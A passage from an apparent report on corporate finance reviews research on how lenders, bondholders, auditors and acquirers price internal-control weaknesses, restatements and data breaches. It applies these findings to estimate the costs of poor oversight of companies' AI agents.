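Companies with weak controls tend to be riskier anyway, so comparing the same borrowers over time is a more convincing test. Kim and colleagues compared similar loans that companies took out before and after their first Section 404 report. Spreads rose for companies that disclosed a weakness and fell for those that did not, so banks seem to have learned something new from the reports, even though they had access to private information. Companies that later fixed their controls borrowed more cheaply again.

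Lenders tightened other terms too. Borrowers with weaknesses were more likely to have to pledge collateral, and fewer lenders joined each of their loans. *Accounting Quality and Debt Concentration* (Lou and Otto, 2014) found that companies relied on fewer types of debt after a weakness, especially a company-level one. The spread doesn't reflect these changes, but a company that has pledged its assets and depends on a few lenders has fewer options when it next needs money.

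Researchers disagree about how material weaknesses affected covenants. In *The Impact of Financial Reporting Quality on Debt Contracting*, Costello and Wittenberg-Moerman (2011) found that lenders used fewer financial covenants and less performance pricing tied to financial ratios after a material weakness. They relied instead on higher prices, more security and performance pricing tied to credit ratings. This makes sense because a limit on debt relative to earnings doesn't protect lenders if the earnings figure is wrong. Kim and colleagues object that the study followed only companies with weaknesses. In their own sample, financial covenants became less common at companies with and without weaknesses, so a general effect of Sarbanes-Oxley may explain at least part of the decline.

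Evidence from audit opinions supports the view that lenders switch between types of covenant. In *Qualified audit opinions and debt contracting*, Chen, He and colleagues (2012) studied companies whose auditors gave anything other than a plain, clean opinion between 1992 and 2009. After such an opinion, lenders reduced their use of financial covenants by 4.4% and increased their use of general covenants by 2.6%. They also charged almost 18 basis points more. In the three years after the auditor returned to a clean opinion, the spread they charged was still 8.6 basis points above its earlier level. If the same held for AI agents, a clean report from an examiner would at first restore only part of the lost trust.

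### When the accounts have to be corrected

A restatement confirms the kind of error that a material weakness only makes possible. *Corporate Misreporting and Bank Loan Contracting* (Graham, Li and Qiu, 2007) compares 1,568 loans that 237 companies took out before restating their accounts with 883 they took out afterwards. The average spread rose from 141 to 223 basis points. The paper attributes 65 to 72 basis points to the restatement, depending on the model, which is more than twice the effect of a disclosed weakness.

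The increase was nearly 50% larger when the restatement involved fraud. It did not depend significantly on whether the company, its auditor or the SEC had prompted the correction, so lenders seem to have cared more about what had gone wrong than about who had found it.

Graham and colleagues also found shorter maturities, more collateral, more covenants, higher fees and fewer lenders per loan. Average maturity fell from 45 months to 35. Shorter loans cost more because the company has to refinance more often. If arranging a $1 billion loan costs $5 million (an invented figure), that works out to $1.33 million a year over 45 months and $1.71 million a year over 35. The difference equals about 4 basis points of extra spread, not counting the risk that credit is scarce when the loan falls due.

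### Bonds and credit ratings

The evidence from bonds is weaker. *Internal Control Disclosures, Monitoring, and the Cost of Debt* (Dhaliwal, Hogan and colleagues, 2011) compared average spreads on traded bonds in the six weeks or so before and after companies' first Section 404 reports, at 46 companies with a material weakness and 531 without. Spreads rose by 24 basis points more at the companies with weaknesses. If disclosure had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time. Reasonable changes to the model increased that probability to 12% or 15%.

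The average hides large differences between groups.

| Companies with a weakness | Number | Change in bond spread, relative to similar companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | +24 basis points |
| With a bank loan | 32 | No rise |
| Without a bank loan | 14 | +143 basis points |
| Rated by S&P or Moody's | 33 | +6 basis points, not significant |
| Unrated | 13 | +80 basis points |

Once Dhaliwal and colleagues accounted for bank loans, being rated made no significant difference. They conclude that bondholders rely on banks to monitor borrowers. A bank that lends to a company has already examined its controls, and bondholders can see from published loan terms what the bank thought. Spreads before the report support this explanation. Companies with weaknesses already paid 3.22 percentage points more than other companies if they had a bank loan, but only 1.69 points more if they did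 not. The groups are tiny, though, and the result for those without a bank loan comes from 14 companies.

Bondholders, like shareholders, reacted more strongly to unexpected weaknesses. Spreads rose by about 136 basis points when companies that had looked unlikely to have a weakness disclosed one, but did not rise for companies that had looked likely to have one. Spreads also rose by about 149 basis points at 11 companies that filed their reports late. Moody's regarded late filing as a sign of the most serious control problems, and a late filing can also breach a covenant.

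Rating agencies had a procedure for control weaknesses from the start. Moody's put weaknesses in specific accounts or transactions in Category A, and company-wide weaknesses, such as those in the control environment, in Category B. Generally, only Category B weaknesses went to the committee that decides on downgrades. Ratings moved little. Dhaliwal and colleagues' figures for 30 rated companies with a weakness show a net shift of one company from the BB range to the B range. The agencies said their ratings already reflected poor controls, and the companies with weaknesses did start with lower ratings, with 43% in the B range or below, against 16% of the others. But another study from the period, by Crabtree and colleagues, found a link between first disclosures of weaknesses and downgrades.

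Moody's two categories would suit AI oversight. A missing daily limit on a retailer's refund agent resembles a Category A problem, because the retailer can fix it in an afternoon. If nobody at a company knows which agents are running, or nobody has the authority to stop them, the company has a Category B problem.

### Why lenders respond more consistently than shareholders

Lenders are repaid no more than they are owed, however well a company does, so they have more to fear from uncertainty than shareholders do. Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million. With sound controls, it will certainly be worth $140 million next year. With poor controls, it is equally likely to be worth $200 million or $80 million, so the average is still $140 million. The lenders' average repayment falls from $100 million to $90 million, because they collect $100 million in the good case and only $80 million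 in the bad one. The shareholders' average rises from $40 million to $50 million, so the uncertainty itself hurts only the lenders. Real control failures usually destroy value as well, which hurts both groups.

Lenders also have better information and more chances to act on it. A bank can ask to see the audit committee's papers, so it can tell a trivial weakness from a serious one better than a shareholder who reads two vague sentences in a filing. It also negotiates with each borrower separately and can reconsider that borrower's controls each time they renegotiate. Roberts and Sufi, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that borrowers and lenders renegotiate 90% of long-term debt contracts at least once before maturity.

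*Accounting quality and debt contracting* (Bharath, Sunder and Sunder) found that companies with poorer accounts prefer to borrow from banks. This may be partly because bondholders are scattered and cannot easily renegotiate. The same difficulty suggests that if markets do price AI oversight, they will do so in bank loans before bonds.

The studies of lenders look more consistent partly because researchers can read a loan's spread in the contract but have to estimate the cost of equity. If they could observe the cost of equity as directly, the studies of shareholders might disagree less.

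### Loans after a data breach

Lenders may respond to accounting weaknesses only because they distrust the accounts. If so, they would worry little about a poorly supervised AI agent that leaves the accounts accurate. Data breaches offer a partial test, because a company that loses customer records has usually failed to control its computer systems, but its published profit may still be correct.

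In *Do Banks Price Firms' Data Breaches?*, Huang and Wang (2021) studied 1,081 bank loans and 139 breaches that occurred between 2005 and 2014. They matched breached companies with others that had seemed equally likely to be breached, then compared how loan terms changed in the two groups. Before the breaches, the terms had moved in parallel. In the first year afterwards, spreads rose by about 40 basis points more at the breached companies, which cost them $3.68 million a year on an average loan. The likelihood of having to pledge collateral rose by 11.4 percentage points, and the average loan had 0.8 more covenants.

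From the second year after the breach, the difference in spread fell to about 7 basis points and was no longer statistically significant. The extra collateral and covenants remained, so banks apparently kept protecting themselves against another breach after they stopped charging a higher spread. For a five-year loan taken out in the first year, a company could estimate the total extra interest by multiplying the first-year cost by five, because the spread is set in the contract. The same calculation would overstate the cost of later loans.

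Spreads rose more after criminal attacks and after breaches that exposed more records. Loan terms also worsened more once states required companies to notify the people affected. Huang and Wang think these laws imposed costs on companies and alerted banks. Companies that took more corrective action, such as hiring outside security experts or improving their systems, received milder terms. That is encouraging for companies considering assurance over AI agents, although the measure doesn't separate outside help from internal repairs.

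Companies with a strong reputation for information technology suffered a larger increase in spreads than other breached companies, probably because banks had assumed their systems were good and felt misled. A previously disclosed accounting weakness made no significant difference, but only about 3% of the loans in the sample involved one, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Binfare (2020), however, found a larger effect at companies that paid less attention to risk management. His overall estimate is similar to Huang and Wang's. He found that breached companies paid spreads 15% to 20% larger, or 27 to 36 basis points on the average pre-breach spread in Huang and Wang's sample. Together, the results on reputation and risk management suggest that a company gains little from being known for good AI oversight unless the oversight is real.

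Lenders also charge for cyber risk before anything goes wrong, but much less. *Do Lenders Price Firms' Cybersecurity Risks?* (Choi, Degryse and Smedts, 2025) found that loan rates were 4 to 13 basis points higher when a company's cyber risk increased. Commercial banks priced the risk more strictly than other lenders. Among banks, the effect came mainly from those that recognised their own cyber risk and had discussed how to manage it. Buying cyber insurance did not lower a borrower's spread.

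Banks seem to have private ways of judging cyber risk. In *Cybersecurity Risk and Bank Loan Contracting*, Sheneman (2019) found that borrowers with higher cyber risk paid more for loans, but the difference was smaller for those with high-quality information technology and larger where lenders faced less competition. She suggests that the SEC's cybersecurity disclosures may matter less to lenders than to small investors, who have no other source. Lenders might therefore not need a public reporting rule for AI agents, as long as they know what to ask borrowers.

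The table puts the estimates in order of size. They come from different periods and methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What lenders or bondholders learned | Higher spread, in basis points | Yearly cost on $1 billion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater cyber risk, before a breach | 4 to 13 | $0.4 to $1.3 million | Choi and colleagues |
| An audit opinion that was not plainly clean | 18 | $1.8 million | Chen and colleagues |
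| A material weakness (bonds) | 24, marginal | $2.4 million | Dhaliwal and colleagues |
| A material weakness (bank loans) | 28 | $2.8 million | Kim and colleagues |
| A data breach, in the first year | 40 | $4.0 million | Huang and Wang |
| A restatement | 65 to 72 | $6.5 to $7.2 million | Graham and colleagues |

Lenders charge most when something has already gone wrong. An AI oversight deficiency that has not yet caused an incident most resembles the top row. In the earlier example of a company with $2 billion of debt, assurance paid for itself if it lowered the spread by 7.5 basis points, which is within the range that Choi and colleagues found. With $500 million of debt, the company needed a reduction of 30 basis points, far above that range. Even with $2 billion of debt, the company could not count on the full reduction, because the study measured how much more lenders charge for higher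 risk, not how much less they would charge after an outside examination.

An incident can also raise borrowing costs more if the borrower already had weak controls. *Do Internal Control Weaknesses and Their Related Adverse Outcomes Impact Municipal Debt* (Edmonds, Leece and Vermeer, 2019) examines local governments, whose auditors report on legal violations and questionable spending as well as on controls. Bond investors charged governments more after such violations or spending, and more still if the auditor had also reported a material weakness in controls. If an AI agent causes a loss, lenders may likewise want to know whether it was an accident at a well-run company or the predictable result of poor oversight.

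### What lenders and rating agencies ask about AI

As of early December 2026, no lender appears to have published the terms of a loan whose interest rate, collateral or covenants depend on how well the borrower oversees its AI agents. Nor does anyone appear to have measured whether loan terms vary with the quality of borrowers' AI oversight. Listed companies have to disclose information about their loan terms, so people would probably notice an explicit AI covenant at a large one. But if a bank added 5 basis points because it disliked a borrower's answers about AI oversight, outsiders couldn't tell.

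Rating agencies have said more than lenders have. In a report of May 26, 2026, S&P analysts wrote that the key factor for credit is typically whether a company's AI governance "has operational authority or is merely advisory", according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. Governance has operational authority if the people responsible for AI can stop a deployment rather than only advise on it. This is a company-level question, and company-level weaknesses cost borrowers the most in Kim and colleagues' study. But the S&P report was mainly about cyberattacks, and it did not specify how many notches of a rating, if any, depend on this factor.

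Many of the nearly 2,000 rated organisations in Moody's 2025 cybersecurity survey had no rules for the safe use of AI tools at work, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. Insurance Day's *One in four businesses not managing AI risk* gives the share in its title. Moody's warned that employees who paste confidential material into public chatbots could cause data breaches, loss of intellectual property and reputational damage. Supervising agents that act on their own is a harder problem, but the survey shows that borrowers differ in how they manage AI use and that a rating agency can collect data on those differences.

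S&P Global already treats cybersecurity as a governance factor when it assesses credit quality, and Moody's Ratings (2026) looked at how quickly organisations fix software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Sectors with more exposure to flaws left open for over 45 days tended to have more cyber incidents afterwards. An equivalent measure for AI agents might be the time a company takes to notice and stop a misbehaving agent. To price this, lenders would need evidence that slower companies later lose more money.

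Most of what the rating agencies have published on AI and credit concerns business prospects. In March 2026 S&P said that AI disruption was unlikely to cause a wave of downgrades among software companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Trigger Wave of Downgrades in Software Sector, S&P Says* (2026). Moody's has warned that companies slow to adopt AI could lose market share and pay more for capital, as Finextra's *Moody's warns slow AI adoption could erode margins and market share* reports. That warning could discourage careful oversight, because a company that holds back its agents until it can supervise them properly may look from outside like a slow adopter.

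S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) lists the main things its analysts watch at companies that build AI infrastructure: whether AI investments earn money, whether demand lasts, whether the industry builds too much, and how to treat contractual commitments that resemble debt. The list does not include supervision of AI agents. For a borrower with tens of billions in commitments, weak demand is a far more obvious cause of default than a badly supervised agent.

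Most failures by a single agent would be too small to worry a lender. If a bank loses 40% of its money in a default, as assumed earlier, an extra 10 basis points of spread covers a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the yearly chance of default. A $3 million refund fraud would raise a large retailer's default risk by far less than that. A lender would have more reason to charge for poor oversight if agents could move large sums, shut down the business or expose it to heavy legal claims, or if the poor oversight suggested poor management elsewhere.

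Such a lender would probably not copy the changes that followed accounting weaknesses, because financial covenants still work if the borrower's accounts are sound. It could instead add general covenants, such as a duty to report serious agent incidents within a few days, a limit on what agents may pay out without human approval, or a yearly report by an independent examiner. Requiring the yearly report would create demand for assurance even without a discount on the spread, because the company would need the report to get the loan.

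Bank supervisors are not yet pushing lenders in this direction. In April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty or misused quantitative model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing fast. The guidance is also not enforceable. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage these tools under general risk management expectations. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

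The guidance covers banks' own models, not their borrowers', but it could still affect what borrowers pay. The banks that charged borrowers for cyber risk were mainly those that had recognised their own cyber risk. A bank with no settled way to judge its own AI agents may therefore be slow to charge a retailer for overseeing its refund agent poorly.

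## Why audit fees rise when controls are weak

Auditors examine a company's controls directly and usually negotiate a new fee each year, so they can charge for a weakness that no investor has heard of. The extra fee is an operating expense rather than part of the cost of capital, but it gives the company a similar reason to improve its controls.

### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work around a formula that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set out in 1983:

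audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but cannot change them. If either is high, the auditor has to lower detection risk by doing more substantive testing, which means checking transactions and balances directly.

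Suppose an auditor is testing a retailer's refunds and, to use invented figures, accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80%. If the controls are good and control risk is 25%, detection risk can be as high as 5% / (80% × 25%), or 25%. If the controls are worthless, control risk is 100% and detection risk can be no higher than 6.25%. Errors count as material only if at least 2% of refunds are wrong. When they are material, a random sample of n refunds has at most a 0.98^n chance of containing no wrong ones, so the auditor picks the smallest n that keeps 0.98^n within the allowed detection risk.

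| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Refunds to check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 69 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 103 |
| 100% | 6.25% | 138 |

An auditor who cannot rely on the controls at all has to check twice as many refunds. If substantive testing took a third of the audit's hours and all of it doubled, total hours would rise by a third.

For a long time, researchers found little evidence that auditors worked this way. According to the review in Hogan and Wilkins's *Evidence on the Audit Risk Model* (2008), studies from before Sarbanes-Oxley found that audit hours rose with inherent risk but not with control risk. Many of those studies used small samples from a single audit firm.

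### Fees at companies with weak controls

Hogan and Wilkins compared audit fees at 284 companies that reported control problems in Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures between November 2003 and November 2004 with fees at 6,451 other companies in the same industries. They used fees from the year before each disclosure to exclude the cost of documenting and repairing the problem. After controlling for size, complexity, losses and other influences, they estimated that an average company would pay $293,746 without a control problem and $394,538 with one, or 34% more.

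The table converts their other regression results into percentages.

| Companies with a control problem | Extra audit fee |
|---|---|
| Significant deficiency only | 23% |
| Material weakness | 41% |
| One isolated problem, such as a single account | 9%, not significant |
| Widespread or multiple problems | 47% |
| Problem recent, or of unclear age | 19% |
| Problem apparently present the year before | 50% |

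Raghunandan and Rama (2006), whom Hogan and Wilkins cite, studied 660 manufacturers in the first year of Section 404. Average audit fees rose by 86% between 2003 and 2004, presumably because auditors now had to test controls at all of them. Companies with a material weakness paid 43% more than the rest in 2004, but the same companies had not paid significantly more in 2003.

That last result seems to contradict Hogan and Wilkins, who found higher fees before the disclosure. A likely explanation is that the auditors in their sample often knew about the problem before it was disclosed, while many of the manufacturers' weaknesses were found only once Section 404 testing began. Auditors cannot charge for a weakness they have not found, and the same would apply to AI agents they never examine.

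Raghunandan and Rama also found that the type of weakness made no difference to the fee. Hoitash, Hoitash and Bedard (2008), in *Internal Control Quality and Audit Pricing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, used a broader sample and found that more severe problems did raise fees more. *An intertemporal analysis of audit fees and section 404 material weaknesses*, which covers 2004 to 2007, supports their finding. Its estimate of the extra fee for a company-level weakness is more than twice that for a weakness in a single account.

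Companies that disclose control problems pay higher audit fees even when their auditors don't have to test controls. Bedard, Hoitash and Hoitash (2008), in *Audit pricing and internal control disclosures among non-accelerated filers*, found this among smaller companies that disclosed problems under Section 302. *Asymmetric Audit Fee Adjustment under Uncertainty* (2026), which uses 4,090 company-years from 2010 to 2022, found that fees still rose with client risk, by about 1.06% for each extra point on a commercial risk score.

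Part of the link may exist because auditors who work longer charge more and find more weaknesses. *Abnormal Audit Fees and Reliability of Internal Control Audit Opinions* found that companies paying unusually high fees were more likely to disclose a material weakness, even after allowing for other causes of weaknesses. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that pressure from the regulator's inspectors led auditors to issue more adverse opinions on controls and charge more. Using the previous year's fees doesn't fully solve this problem, since extra work in 2003 could have uncovered the weakness that a company disclosed in 2004.

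### Extra work or a charge for legal risk

An auditor might charge more when controls are weak because the audit takes longer. It might also add a premium for legal risk, since investors may sue if it misses an error. An audit that takes 1,500 hours at $200 an hour costs $300,000. If weak controls raise the fee by 35%, to $405,000, the auditor may have worked 2,025 hours at the same rate, or 1,800 hours at $225. US companies publish the fee but not the hours, so Hogan and Wilkins could not rule out that a premium explained their result.

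South Korean companies have to publish both their audit fees and the hours their auditors work. *Auditors' Fee Premiums and Low-Quality Internal Controls* (2021) used these figures and found that auditors worked more hours for clients with weak controls and also charged them a premium. The premium appeared where the weaknesses were severe and where other parts of the company's governance were poor. The result held in comparisons of the same companies over time, so fixed differences between companies are unlikely to explain it.

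Data on hours cannot show that a higher hourly rate is payment for legal risk alone, because the auditor may have sent more partners and specialists, who cost more per hour. The split between extra work and the risk premium could also differ in the United States, where auditors face different liability rules. The Korean study calls the premium a deadweight loss to clients, because it buys them no extra checking. The split matters less to a company deciding whether to fix its controls, since good controls would reduce both parts of the bill.

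### Fees after a repair, and auditors who leave

Fees fall slowly after a company repairs its controls. Munsif and colleagues (2011), in *Audit Fees after Remediation of Internal Control Weaknesses*, followed companies that received an adverse report in the first year of Section 404, fixed the problem in the second and had clean reports in the third and fourth. In the third year they still paid 32% more than companies with four clean reports, and in the fourth year 21% more. For a company whose audit would otherwise cost $1 million a year, that adds up to an extra $530,000 over those two years. The *intertemporal analysis* likewise found fees 19% higher three years after remediation, and a premium nearly twice as large for companies with adverse opinions in consecutive years.

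Auditors may stay cautious because they doubt the repair will last. Companies that once had weak controls may also be harder to audit in ways the researchers didn't measure. If so, part of the premium has nothing to do with the old weakness, and repairing the controls wouldn't remove that part.

*Internal control weaknesses and client risk management* (2009) examined the first year of Section 404 and found that, as control risk increased, auditors tended first to raise fees, then to modify their opinions and finally to resign. Replacing an auditor who resigns can be expensive. New auditors usually offer a discount, but Hogan and Wilkins's estimates imply that a control problem raised the fee by about 59% for companies in their first two years with an auditor, compared with 24% for companies that had been with their auditor longer.

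### Fees after cyber incidents

A data breach gives the auditor more work, even though it often leaves last year's accounts correct. As Rosati, Gogolin and Lynn explain in *Audit Firm Assessments of Cyber-Security Risk* (2019), the auditor has to evaluate how the client has accounted for losses, claims and liabilities from the incident. In their sample of 5,687 companies, breached companies paid 12% more for their audits, and others in the same industry paid 5% more. The increase was temporary, and they found no sign that auditors had revised their view of the client's risk when they matched breached companies with similar ones.

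Li, No and Boritz (2020), in *Are External Auditors Concerned about Cyber Incidents?*, also found higher audit fees after incidents, mainly severe ones. Auditors did not charge for cyber risk beforehand, whereas the lenders studied by Choi and colleagues did. Fees rose less at companies that had disclosed their cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies whose fees rose more later had fewer incidents. The closer audit may have led them to improve their security, or they may have decided to spend more on both auditing and security.

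### Clients that use AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have measured whether audit fees depend on how well clients supervise their AI agents. Existing studies measure how much clients use AI, and their findings on how this affects fees conflict.

Park, Wu and colleagues, in *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, used the annual reports of US public companies from 2010 to 2022 and found no systematic change in audit fees, on average, when clients adopted AI. Fees fell when companies used AI in their internal processes, while AI in products and services led auditors to look more closely. Companies with AI in their products later restated their accounts more often, though not because of material misstatements. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that auditors caught more errors.

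In China, by contrast, *Corporate investments in artificial intelligence and audit costs* (Saleh, Alhaleh and colleagues, 2026) found that AI investment raised audit costs in a sample of 26,654 company-years from 2016 to 2023. *Do auditors charge clients with higher audit fees for blockchain investments?* (Chen, Huang and Xiao, 2025) found the same for blockchain investment and traced the increase to higher audit risk and more work. Costs may have risen simply because new systems are complicated to audit. The studies don't show that auditors reward careful supervision, and most of the data predate the widespread use of AI agents.

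Audit partners surveyed by the Center for Audit Quality in spring 2026 expected AI and technological disruption to be the greatest risks facing companies over the next year, according to Deloitte's *CAQ Releases Audit Partner Pulse Survey* (2026). But auditors' own use of AI may push fees down. KPMG argued that AI had made audits cheaper, and its own auditor, Grant Thornton, cut the fee by 14% to $357,000, according to The Hans India's *KPMG Pushes Auditor for Lower Fees*. If such discounts spread, a higher charge for poor AI oversight will be harder to detect in the total fee.

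### Which AI agents would affect the fee

Under the audit risk model, fees should be higher wherever a poorly supervised agent affects the accounts. If the retailer's refund agent keeps incomplete logs, the auditor cannot rely on them and may have to check 138 refunds instead of 69. The auditor only has to know about the agent and examine it for this to happen, so neither public disclosure nor an agreed standard for AI oversight is needed. Complete logs could make the audit cheaper than it was when employees handled refunds, which would be consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that fees were lower for AI in internal processes.

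The extra cost would usually be modest, because one agent affects only part of the audit. The median audit fee among S&P 500 companies was $7.96 million for fiscal 2024, according to FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives. If refunds took up 5% of audit hours and that work doubled, a company paying the median fee would owe about $400,000 more. A company that doesn't know which agents are posting entries to its ledger has a much wider problem, more like the company-level weaknesses that raised fees most.

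If an AI agent emails one customer's address to another customer, the auditor has nothing extra to test until the company is fined or sued. Evidence from cyber incidents suggests that audit fees would then rise for about a year.

*Internal control risk and audit fees*, a Chinese study, however, found that fees rose with weaknesses outside financial reporting but not with weaknesses inside it. Auditors may have treated operational failures as a warning about management or future claims. But the companies reported on their controls voluntarily, so those that disclosed such weaknesses may have been unusual. The study shows that auditors can charge more for failures outside the accounts, but it is weak evidence that US auditors would, since US companies don't have to report on such controls.

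### The fee compared with the cost of borrowing

For a small company with a material weakness, the increase in audit fees can cost more than the increase in interest. In Hogan and Wilkins's sample, the median company with a control problem had assets of $192 million, and median long-term debt was 13% of assets, which suggests debt of about $25 million. The table applies Hogan and Wilkins's 34% fee increase and the 28 basis points of extra interest that Kim and colleagues found on bank loans.

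| Company | Debt | Extra audit fee per year | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company in the fee study | $25 million | $0.1 million | $0.07 million |
| Median S&P 500 audit fee | $1 billion | $2.7 million | $2.8 million |
| Median S&P 500 audit fee | $5 billion | $2.7 million | $14 million |

The figures for large companies are rough, because the 34% comes mostly from much smaller ones. After a data breach, higher loan rates can cost a company more than higher audit fees. A 12% increase in the median S&P 500 fee is about $1 million, while the 40 basis points that Huang and Wang found would cost $4 million a year on $1 billion of loans. Shareholders of small companies can also lose far more than the extra fee. In the earlier example, a $50 million company lost $2.1 million in value, while paying an extra $100,000 in fees for four years comes to $0.4 million.

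Lower audit fees would not pay for a control programme on the scale of Section 404. In research commissioned by the large audit firms, Charles River Associates found that 90 large companies spent an average of $7.8 million each on compliance in 2004, of which only about $1.9 million was audit fees.

The case for independent assurance over AI agents is weaker still, because the auditor can inspect the retailer's refund logs without another examiner's report. Most of the $400,000 saving would therefore come from keeping good logs. The Chinese study found that voluntary assurance over internal control reduced the extra fee, but companies that choose to be examined may have better controls anyway. In the earlier example of a company with $2 billion of debt, assurance cost $2.3 million a year and saved $0.3 million on the audit and $0.5 million on deals, so the company's annual interest had to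 fall by $1.5 million, or 7.5 basis points, for it to break even. Without the audit saving, interest would have to fall by $1.8 million, or 9 basis points.

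## How acquirers adjust price and contract terms

An acquirer, like an auditor, can examine a company's controls from the inside. It has more to lose than an auditor because it takes on liability for the company's past mistakes. If it finds a weakness, it can offer less, make the seller cover certain losses after the sale, insure against those losses or walk away. A lower price therefore reflects only part of what the weakness costs the seller.

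### Due diligence and the price

Due diligence is the buyer's investigation of the business it plans to acquire. *How Does Management Respond to Tax Risk* notes that the target usually shares private information only after the buyer has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the target is a listed US company, the buyer generally sees little private information before it announces the deal, and does much of its checking after signing the deal (Skaife and Wangerin, 2013, *Target Financial Reporting Quality and M&A Deals that Go Bust*). It bases its first offer on public information, including any control weakness the target has disclosed.

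Buyers seem to use those disclosures. Chan, Mo and Yorke, in *Informativeness of Internal Control Weakness Disclosure on Acquirers' M&A Decisions*, found that acquirers offered lower premiums for targets that disclosed control weaknesses than for targets that reported effective controls. The premium is how much an offer exceeds the target's earlier share price. That price may already have fallen because of the weakness, so a lower premium suggests that acquirers applied a further discount. It could also mean that fewer rivals bid for such companies, or that buyers saw less to gain from owning them.

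Acquirers also paid for these targets with less cash and more of their own shares, which leaves the target's owners with part of the risk. If a company worth $900 million buys a target with $100 million of new shares, the target's owners hold 10% of the combined business. They would then bear $2 million of a hidden $20 million loss, but none of it if they had been paid in cash.

Amel-Zadeh and Zhang (2014), in *The Economic Consequences of Financial Restatements*, found that companies that had recently restated their accounts were less likely to receive a takeover bid than similar companies that had not. Their chance of a bid in the following 12 months was 3.2%, against 5.7% for the others, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2014). If a bid would raise the share price by 30% (an invented figure), the lower chance of a bid would cost shareholders, on average, about 0.75% of the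 company's value. The study also found some evidence that buyers paid less for restating companies relative to their size or earnings. A control weakness that had not led to a restatement would probably have a smaller effect.

A buyer can also accept protection in the contract in place of part of a price cut. Suppose it is about to pay $100 million for a small retailer and finds that the retailer's refund agent kept incomplete logs. Proper logging would cost $0.5 million to install, and there is a 10% chance that customers whose data the agent leaked will bring claims worth $8 million. A buyer that took on both costs would want $1.3 million off the price. If the seller agreed to pay any claims, the buyer would want only $0.5 million off, but the weakness would still cost the seller $1.3 million on average. Studies that look only at prices would leave out the $0.8 million in expected claims.

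### Promises, escrows and insurance

In the contract, the seller makes representations and warranties, which are statements about the business that give the buyer a remedy if they prove false. A seller might state that it follows its own AI policy, or that it has had no security breach. The seller lists any exceptions in a schedule, so negotiating these statements can reveal problems before the parties sign.

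Sellers often limit their statements in the contract to what they know. This favours companies with poor oversight of their AI agents. A retailer whose agent keeps no logs can truthfully say that it knows of no improper refunds, while a retailer with complete logs has to list any that the logs show. A buyer would learn more from a statement that the logs exist and are complete.

If one of the seller's statements proves false, the seller may owe the buyer compensation for the loss, called an indemnity. To cover this, the parties often put part of the price in escrow, an account a third party holds until the time for claims runs out. Many buyers also take out representations and warranties insurance, which pays them if the seller's statements were wrong.

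SRS Acquiom, which handles payments after acquisitions, surveys these terms each year. Its 2026 study covers more than 2,300 private-company acquisitions that closed from 2020 to 2025. *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fasken, reports that about 46% of the deals had insurance. The insured deals had far smaller escrows.

| Deals closed in 2025 | Average indemnity escrow, share of price | Median | Median on a $100 million sale |
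|---|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | 11.3% | 10.0% | $10 million |
| With insurance | 2.2% | 0.5% | $0.5 million |

An escrow costs the seller money even if the buyer never makes a claim. Suppose $10 million from a $100 million sale sits in escrow for 18 months and earns 4 percentage points a year less than the seller could have earned elsewhere. The seller loses $0.6 million, or 0.6% of the price. On the same terms, an extra $1 million escrow for AI risks would cost the seller only $60,000, and the larger cost would come from the buyer's claims.

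Insurance relieves the seller of most of that cost, but policies normally exclude problems the buyer already knows about. The buyer and seller therefore still have to negotiate price and indemnity for any weakness found in due diligence. Insurers take on the risk of weaknesses that nobody finds, which gives them a reason to ask about controls themselves.

Contracts also set closing conditions, which must be met before the buyer has to complete the purchase. A buyer may be able to withdraw if the seller's statements are seriously wrong, or if the business suffers a material adverse effect, meaning severe and lasting damage. Buyers of listed companies depend heavily on these conditions, because the target's scattered shareholders rarely agree to indemnify the buyer.

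Deals for companies with poor accounts are less likely to close. In Amel-Zadeh and Zhang's sample, bidders for companies that had restated their accounts were more likely to withdraw, or took longer to complete. *The Role of Accounting Quality in the M&A Market* found that deals for companies with good accounts closed faster and more often. A failed deal can cost the target's shareholders the whole premium. With a 30% premium, each extra percentage point in the chance of failure costs them an expected 0.3% or so of the company's value before the bid.

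### Weak controls at the buyer

Other research examines whether buyers with weak internal controls make worse acquisitions. Harp and Barnes (2018), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Acquisition Performance*, found that buyers that had disclosed a Section 302 weakness before announcing an acquisition performed significantly worse afterwards. They argue that managers with unreliable internal figures choose worse targets, and that weak controls make it harder to integrate the new business.

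CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Buyers Pay a Premium for Their Weak Financial Controls* (2016) describes a study of 381 acquisitions between 2003 and 2014 in which the buyer had disclosed a material weakness and the target had not. Compared with matched buyers without a disclosed weakness, these buyers had a worse share-price reaction to the announcement and performed worse later. The buyer's own shareholders bear this cost of weak controls, but the study doesn't show that anyone paid less for a seller with weak controls.

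Buyers also differ in how thoroughly they investigate a company before buying it. Wangerin found in *M&A Due Diligence, Post-Acquisition Performance, and Financial Reporting for Business Combinations* that buyers who did less due diligence had lower profits afterwards and were more likely to write down the value of what they had bought. Some of them may have missed weaknesses that would have led a more careful buyer to negotiate a lower price.

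### Verizon and Yahoo

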